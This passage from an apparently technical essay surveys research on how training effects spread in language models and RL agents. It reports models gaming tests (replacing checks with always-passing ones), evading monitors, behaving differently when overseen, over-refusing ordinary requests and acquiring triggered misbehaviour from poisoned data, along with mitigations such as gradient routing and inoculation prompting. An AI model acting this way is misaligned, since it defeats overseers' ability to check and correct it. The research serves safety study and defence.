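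The model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% on everyday conversations. Some caution had therefore spread to ordinary requests, as in the experiments on over-refusal. But refusals do not account for all the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that both models answered.

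A model might also behave well only because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, which makes them less likely to be recognized as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was 3.6 percentage points, well below the average for the full set. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to artificial tests.

How far the traits spread also depends on how different the tests really are. A coding test that catches cheating and a health conversation that rewards honesty share little vocabulary, but both may depend on a general tendency toward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis. They compared the scores of many OpenAI models on different alignment tests and found an average correlation of only about 0.11, although a single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, more than chance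 would produce. This suggests that the tests share something, but it is not evidence that good behavior is a single trait.

The reported error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs. The study also covers only one developer's models and relies partly on that developer's internal tests. Still, the health-only experiment and the control with a different reward make it unlikely that all the transfer is accidental.

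### Resistance to later training

The researchers then took the model that had received beneficial training and trained it on the same bad medical advice that had caused broad damage in the earlier test. Its scores on the two health tests fell by 0.31 and 0.21, almost as much as before, but its scores outside health fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. The model had learned much of the bad medical behavior while keeping most of its good behavior elsewhere.

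The example with b and c shows how this could happen. If earlier training had pushed c a long way toward harmless answers, later training might still change answers to medical prompts through parameters specific to those prompts. A moderate rise in c would then leave harmful answers rare on other prompts. The experiment does not test this explanation. Its comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from the standard 95% of the training, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

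Another test compared the model with beneficial training to the proper baseline. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice improved both models by nearly the same amount. The training had made the model harder to steer toward harmful answers without making it less responsive to useful instructions.

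### Why varied training favors general strategies

In the example with b and c, more of the learned change went into the shared parameter as the number of prompts grew. The same reasoning applies to strategies that work in many training environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model works out what will score highly and does it, whatever the task. Such a model might behave well while a grader is checking its work and badly when it predicts no penalty.

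Suppose a model trains for 1,000 updates, divided equally among N tasks. Each update adds 1 unit to a skill specific to the task being trained and 0.1 units to a general skill that helps on every task. By the end, each specific skill has improved by 1,000/N units and the general skill by 100. With two tasks, each specific skill improves by 500 units, five times as much as the general skill. With fifty tasks, each specific skill improves by 20 units, a fifth as much as the general skill, even though the total amount of training is the same.

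*Physics of RL*, an essay that predates the larger study described below, develops this idea into a toy model. It divides a language model's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that use a task-specific skill. The kind that earns more reward becomes more common. Each skill also improves with use, and improvements transfer between tasks depending on how similar the tasks are.

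On a single task, reward-seeking can come to dominate task-specific skills if it starts out more effective or improves quickly enough to catch up. Adding tasks makes both improve faster, but it gives a bigger boost to whichever transfers better. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills, enough variety in training makes it dominant even if it was rare at first, though the rarer it was, the more variety is needed.

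All of this depends on interference. Without it, the toy model would reduce to separate problems, and adding tasks would make no difference. A large enough table could also earn full reward by storing the right action for each situation, without reasoning about reward.

The essay's assumptions are strong. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, adds up transfers between tasks, and assumes that learning a task directly does not help reward-seeking at the same task. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies in that context easier to learn. Varied training may therefore favor whatever works across tasks, which could be a habit of honesty if the rewards consistently favor it.

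In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning, and argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the debate about how traits spread.

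There is some evidence that reward-seeking increases during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of this training and trained each on documents describing a conflict between what its grader rewarded and what its users or developers wanted. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so these results do not show whether variety explains the difference.

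Training on varied problems also does not necessarily produce one strategy for all of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies on different problems, drawing on strategies it had already learned from its original training data. A network that can distinguish the problems may keep several strategies if each gets more reward on its own kind of problem. In the calculation with N tasks, this corresponds to specific skills that start with a large enough advantage to stay ahead.

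### Tracing misbehavior to its cause

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had changed in training and compared the resulting model with one that lacked the change. People who notice misbehavior in a deployed model usually have only the final weights. Even searching the training data for similar prompts may not reveal the cause, because the misbehavior may have come from training on an unrelated task.

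A harmful behavior may also have no single cause. Suppose thousands of small updates raise the log-odds of a harmful answer from −8 to 0. Halfway through, at −4, the answer's probability has risen only from 0.03% to 1.8%, and a test with fifty samples could easily miss it. The second half raises the probability to 50%. Someone looking at the model's answers would probably blame the later updates, although the earlier ones raised the log-odds just as much.

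The Price equation can help developers locate such a change only if they have saved the model before and after each update and can score the trait. For the hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues saved 101 checkpoints in each run and sampled about a thousand responses per update to each of the two versions of the questions. The result identifies an update but not the training examples responsible, and each update in that experiment combined 128 responses. To separate their effects, developers would need the kernel, at that stage of training, between each response and the prompts where the model misbehaves.

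Developers also have to know which trait to measure. A model's actions during training may fit several motives equally well. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains motives less than it constrains actions, which makes behavior outside the training environments hard to predict. A trait that nobody measured during training might show up only after deployment.

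*Physics of RL* calls the analysis of existing training runs "hopelessly difficult" because researchers cannot examine each assumption separately. The essay recommends first studying small models, where researchers can set the relevant quantities themselves, and then looking for the same patterns in large training runs. Outside researchers would also need access to training as it happens. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their tasks is to investigate whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.

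## Ways to limit the spread or do without independence

Developers who cannot trace a change in behavior to its source may still be able to limit how far the effects of training spread across states. The most direct way is to make the learner more like a table.

### Features that overlap less

Tile coding, which kept the linear learner in the two-room experiment from forgetting, does this by hand. The designer overlaps several grids, each slightly offset. A state lies in one tile of each grid, and its estimated value is the sum of those tiles' weights. The kernel between two states is the number of tiles they share. With four grids, a state shares four tiles with itself, perhaps three with a close neighbor, and none with a distant state. An update that raises the state's estimate by 1 raises the neighbor's by 0.75 and doesn't change the distant state's.

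As with a table, the learner learns nothing about regions it has not visited. If the warehouse's two yards have separate tiles, a slip on ice in one would not make the robot careful in the other. The number of tiles also grows quickly with each variable added to the state, and the designer has to decide in advance which states to keep apart.

A network can learn features that overlap less between states. Sparse features and contrastive refinement both reduce this overlap but don't eliminate it. On Cart-pole, sparse features cut the damage from the worst last-layer updates by more than two-thirds.

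Another option is to train directly for less harmful interference. Liu and colleagues' online-aware training seeks weights that will still give small errors on stored transitions after several more updates. The algorithm makes a few trial updates on small batches, then moves the original weights part of the way toward the result. This favors weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, so that learning from one batch also helps with the others. The method therefore aims to make interference helpful rather than to eliminate it, as a table would.

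Liu and colleagues tested this on Cart-pole and the two-link arm, with 30 runs per setting. Without target networks, the new objective substantially reduced both interference and the loss of performance, and the agents earned more reward. Making the batches 10 to 40 times larger worked much less well, and in two cases increased interference. But these tests measured performance, not whether an agent continued to avoid a hazard. The objective also averages errors over stored transitions, so a dangerous state that the agent rarely visits hardly affects it.

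### Keeping old cases in the data

Replay is meant to restore persistence while still letting the network generalize. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a form of replay that favors experience from long after an interruption. This would help if an interruption leaves an agent in unusual states for some time afterwards. They also hoped that more efficient replay would make up for the extra exploration that safely interruptible learning requires.

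The proposal would not correct the estimate in the example where one weight represents the value of "go" in both states A and B. The interruptions there left 10 trials of "go" in A and 30 in B, all uninterrupted, so favoring uninterrupted experience would change nothing. The learner would instead have to make up for the missing trials. The overseer blocked 60 of 70 attempts in A, so counting each of the 10 remaining trials seven times would restore the weight to 70/100 = 0.7.

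In general, each trial would count 1/p times, where p is the probability that the overseer lets the attempt through. Safe interruptibility requires the agent to eventually comply almost every time, so p approaches zero and 1/p grows without limit. If one attempt in 1,000 goes through, a single unlucky reward counts 1,000 times.

Replaying rare events more often is not always enough either. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, it did not stop the DQN from falling. Intrinsic fear, which trains a separate danger model on disasters, did stop the falls.

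In fine-tuning, the equivalent of replay is to mix safe examples with the risky ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better, but 0.41% of answers to the code-like prompts were still misaligned, compared with none for the original model.

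Training on the mixture had led the model to treat two groups of states differently, as a tabular learner would. It behaved well in ordinary conversation and behaved badly only on prompts that resembled the insecure code.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data, meaning data that could give a model an unwanted trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harmless trait, answering in German. A model trained on the poisoned data alone never did so. With clean data added, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing a feature that marked the poisoned examples, and on none of the other prompts. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned data alone did not have this effect. In another experiment, with examples of reward hacking, adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to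 15.7% on prompts with the marking feature.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the marking feature always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the trait, and the learner mostly associates the trait with the task. The clean data contains the task without the trait, which makes the marking feature the better explanation.

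The kernel formula gives the effect of one example on a network in its current state, but the effects of whole datasets do not simply add up. An audit that tests suspicious data in isolation could therefore miss problems that appear only when the data is combined with other data. The language-model experiments used two small open models, and unrelated clean data usually weakened the effect or produced none, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each example's source before combining datasets, but they have not tested this.

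### Routing updates into a removable part

Instead of changing the data, developers can control which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block part of the gradient for chosen training examples. In the simplest case, the update becomes

Δw = α δ(x) m(x) ∇Q(x),

where m(x) is a list with a 1 for every weight that may learn from example x and a 0 for every other weight. The network still uses all its weights to compute its output. After training, the developers can delete the part that learned the unwanted behavior.

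Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are r + f on every prompt, where r starts at −4 and f at 0, giving a probability of 1.8%. Ordinary training on harmful examples until the probability reaches 82% raises r and f by 2.75 each. Deleting f then leaves the log-odds at −1.25 and the probability at 22%. If developers instead route these examples to f, so that training changes only f, then f rises by 5.5 and r stays at −4. Deleting f now returns the probability to 1.8%. Routing does not reduce interference during training, since the harmful answer still has a probability of 82% on every prompt until f is deleted, but it lets developers remove the effect afterward.

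Routing can also help with harmful examples that nobody has labeled, which update both r and f. The gap between the model's prediction and a harmful training answer is 0.98 at the start but only 0.18 once f has risen, so an unlabeled example then changes r less than a fifth as much as before. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of effect absorption. Features in the routed part already help to predict related examples, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

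Cloud and colleagues tested routing in reinforcement learning on a 5 by 5 grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. The supervisor wanted the agent to go to the diamond but could see which goal it reached in only some runs. The agent could tell which goals were under oversight. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid a ghost that was under oversight but go to a nearby one that was not. Cloud and colleagues instead routed each observed run to one of two modules, depending on the goal reached, and used only the diamond module after training. With 5% of goals under oversight, this agent did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

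Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added two sets of new weights, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged a response as cheating, only the second set learned from it; otherwise, both did. They also trained the model on a separate coding task with only the first set active, so that the model would work after the second set was deleted.

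A model with 8 billion weights played an arithmetic game in which it could cheat in several ways, such as replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. A monitor recognized only that form of cheating.

| Training method | Attempts with any form of cheating |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged responses | About 26% |
| Two sets of weights without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| Routing, after deletion | Nearly 0% |

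The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model learned another form. With routing, the monitor did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. Before the deletion, the routed model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, its solve rate in a version of the game where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

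Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents, half of which contained cheating. They labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data and 80% for the same design without routing. Without such a prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary use. It also included only one training run per method.

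Routing restores a limited form of local updating, since flagged responses do not directly change the weights that developers keep. But cheating that the monitor misses still changes those weights, and absorption may not protect against this. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence that absorption explains their results. In the arithmetic game, the model may never have developed undetectable cheating simply because it was already earning its reward through detectable cheating. Routing can also store useful skills in the part of the model that developers delete. In some settings the full model cheats every time, so it never produces an honest solution to learn from.

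### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt and leaves the weights and the training answers alone. During training, developers include an instruction in the prompt to show the unwanted behavior, and they remove the instruction afterwards. Two groups published the method in October 2025, both in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

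The usual explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose training would raise the probability of a cheating answer to 90%, and the model starts at 2% without the instruction and 80% with it. Training then has to raise the log-probability by ln(0.9/0.02) = 3.81 without the instruction, but only by ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 with it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining the behavior away, because the increase no longer has to come from a change in the model when the instruction already produces it. The kernel between prompts with and without the instruction may be as large as before, but each update is smaller, so less of the change spreads to prompts without the instruction.

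Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. In other experiments, an instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, though the model still learned to write such code. A similarly worded instruction that left out the unwanted behavior did not work.

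Wichers and colleagues reduced unwanted behavior in four settings, including code that passes only the visible test and agreement with a user's wrong answers. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the behavior before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, but training with them still reduced cheating, so smaller updates cannot fully explain the effect. The model may also learn to connect the behavior with the instruction.

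If so, similar prompts should bring the behavior back, and Dubiński and colleagues found that they do. After training on one of their datasets, a model answered as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of ten models used the persona in at most 1% of answers. The persona returned in nearly all answers when the prompt included the training instruction, and often returned when the prompt said the opposite. Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem. In a different experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's.

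A variant that applies inoculation earlier in training has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a single cue in the system prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring a behavior back more strongly when their activations are more similar to those on the training prompts, and that similarity in wording was a weaker predictor. Because the kernel depends on such activations, it may help explain which prompts bring the behavior back, although the evidence is only a correlation.

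According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It can make a model behave better by default, but it does not remove the unwanted behavior from every state. Unlike gradient routing, it also leaves no separate part of the model for developers to delete.

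### Putting a bound in place of independence

None of these methods makes a network fully state-independent, so a safety argument about networks has to tolerate some interference. For interruptions, part of such an argument already exists. Langlois and Everitt proved that the exact solution of the Bellman optimality equation does not depend on interruptions. Suppose a network satisfies the equation only approximately, with the two sides differing by at most ε for every state and action. Let e be the largest distance between any estimate and its correct value. Computing the right-hand side of the equation from the estimates shrinks this distance to at most γe, so

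e ≤ ε + γe, and therefore e ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The warehouse robot values going out at 9 and sorting at 8.7. If both estimates are within 0.15 of these values, the robot still ranks the two actions correctly. That requires ε to be below 0.015 when γ = 0.9, and below 0.0015 when γ = 0.99. The argument holds regardless of how the network stores its estimates or how often anyone interrupted the robot.

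ε is hard to measure because it is the largest error over all states, including those the agent never visits. Liu and colleagues measure only an average, though they note that researchers with a simulator can calculate these errors for small problems. Researchers could check every state in an environment as small as the off-switch grid.

Such a check covers the network only at the time it is made. If the agent keeps learning, we must also bound the side effects of later updates. Suppose the robot's indoor estimates start out correct and each update elsewhere moves them by at most 0.00001. The ranking is then guaranteed to stay correct for just under 15,000 updates, which is very few for a deep learner. Regular training on the indoor state gives a more useful bound. If each round of updates adds an error of at most d from other states and then removes a fraction c of the total error, the error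 never exceeds d/c. With d = 0.001 and c = 0.01, it stays within 0.1 however long training lasts, provided the targets stay fixed.

To use such a bound, developers would have to track the kernel and the errors throughout training for every state that matters to safety. Lu and colleagues measured a kernel of this kind on a small sample of prompts, but they used it to explain over-refusal, which requires much less than a guarantee would.

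Developers can instead prove safety for a restricted class of approximators. With tile coding, they can check from the grids alone that two regions share no weights. Linear Bellman completeness would allow more generalization, but developers would have to verify it in the real environment, where a single step that violates the condition can make it fail.

### Testing states outside the training data

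For language models, the set of states is too large for either kind of proof, but developers can test behavior on prompts that were not in the training data. Several of the studies above did this for safety properties, including cheating, refusals and broad misalignment. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior on prompts of that kind is below about 3/n. Ward and colleagues found no cheating on 99 tasks, which is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%.

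The limit applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, so more tests with road trips would not have revealed that 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

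Tests therefore have to include prompts that resemble each part of the training data in subject, format and system prompt. Comparing activations might help developers find prompts they would not have thought of, but the evidence so far comes from two behaviors in one family of models. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after every further stage of training, because each stage changes the shared weights.
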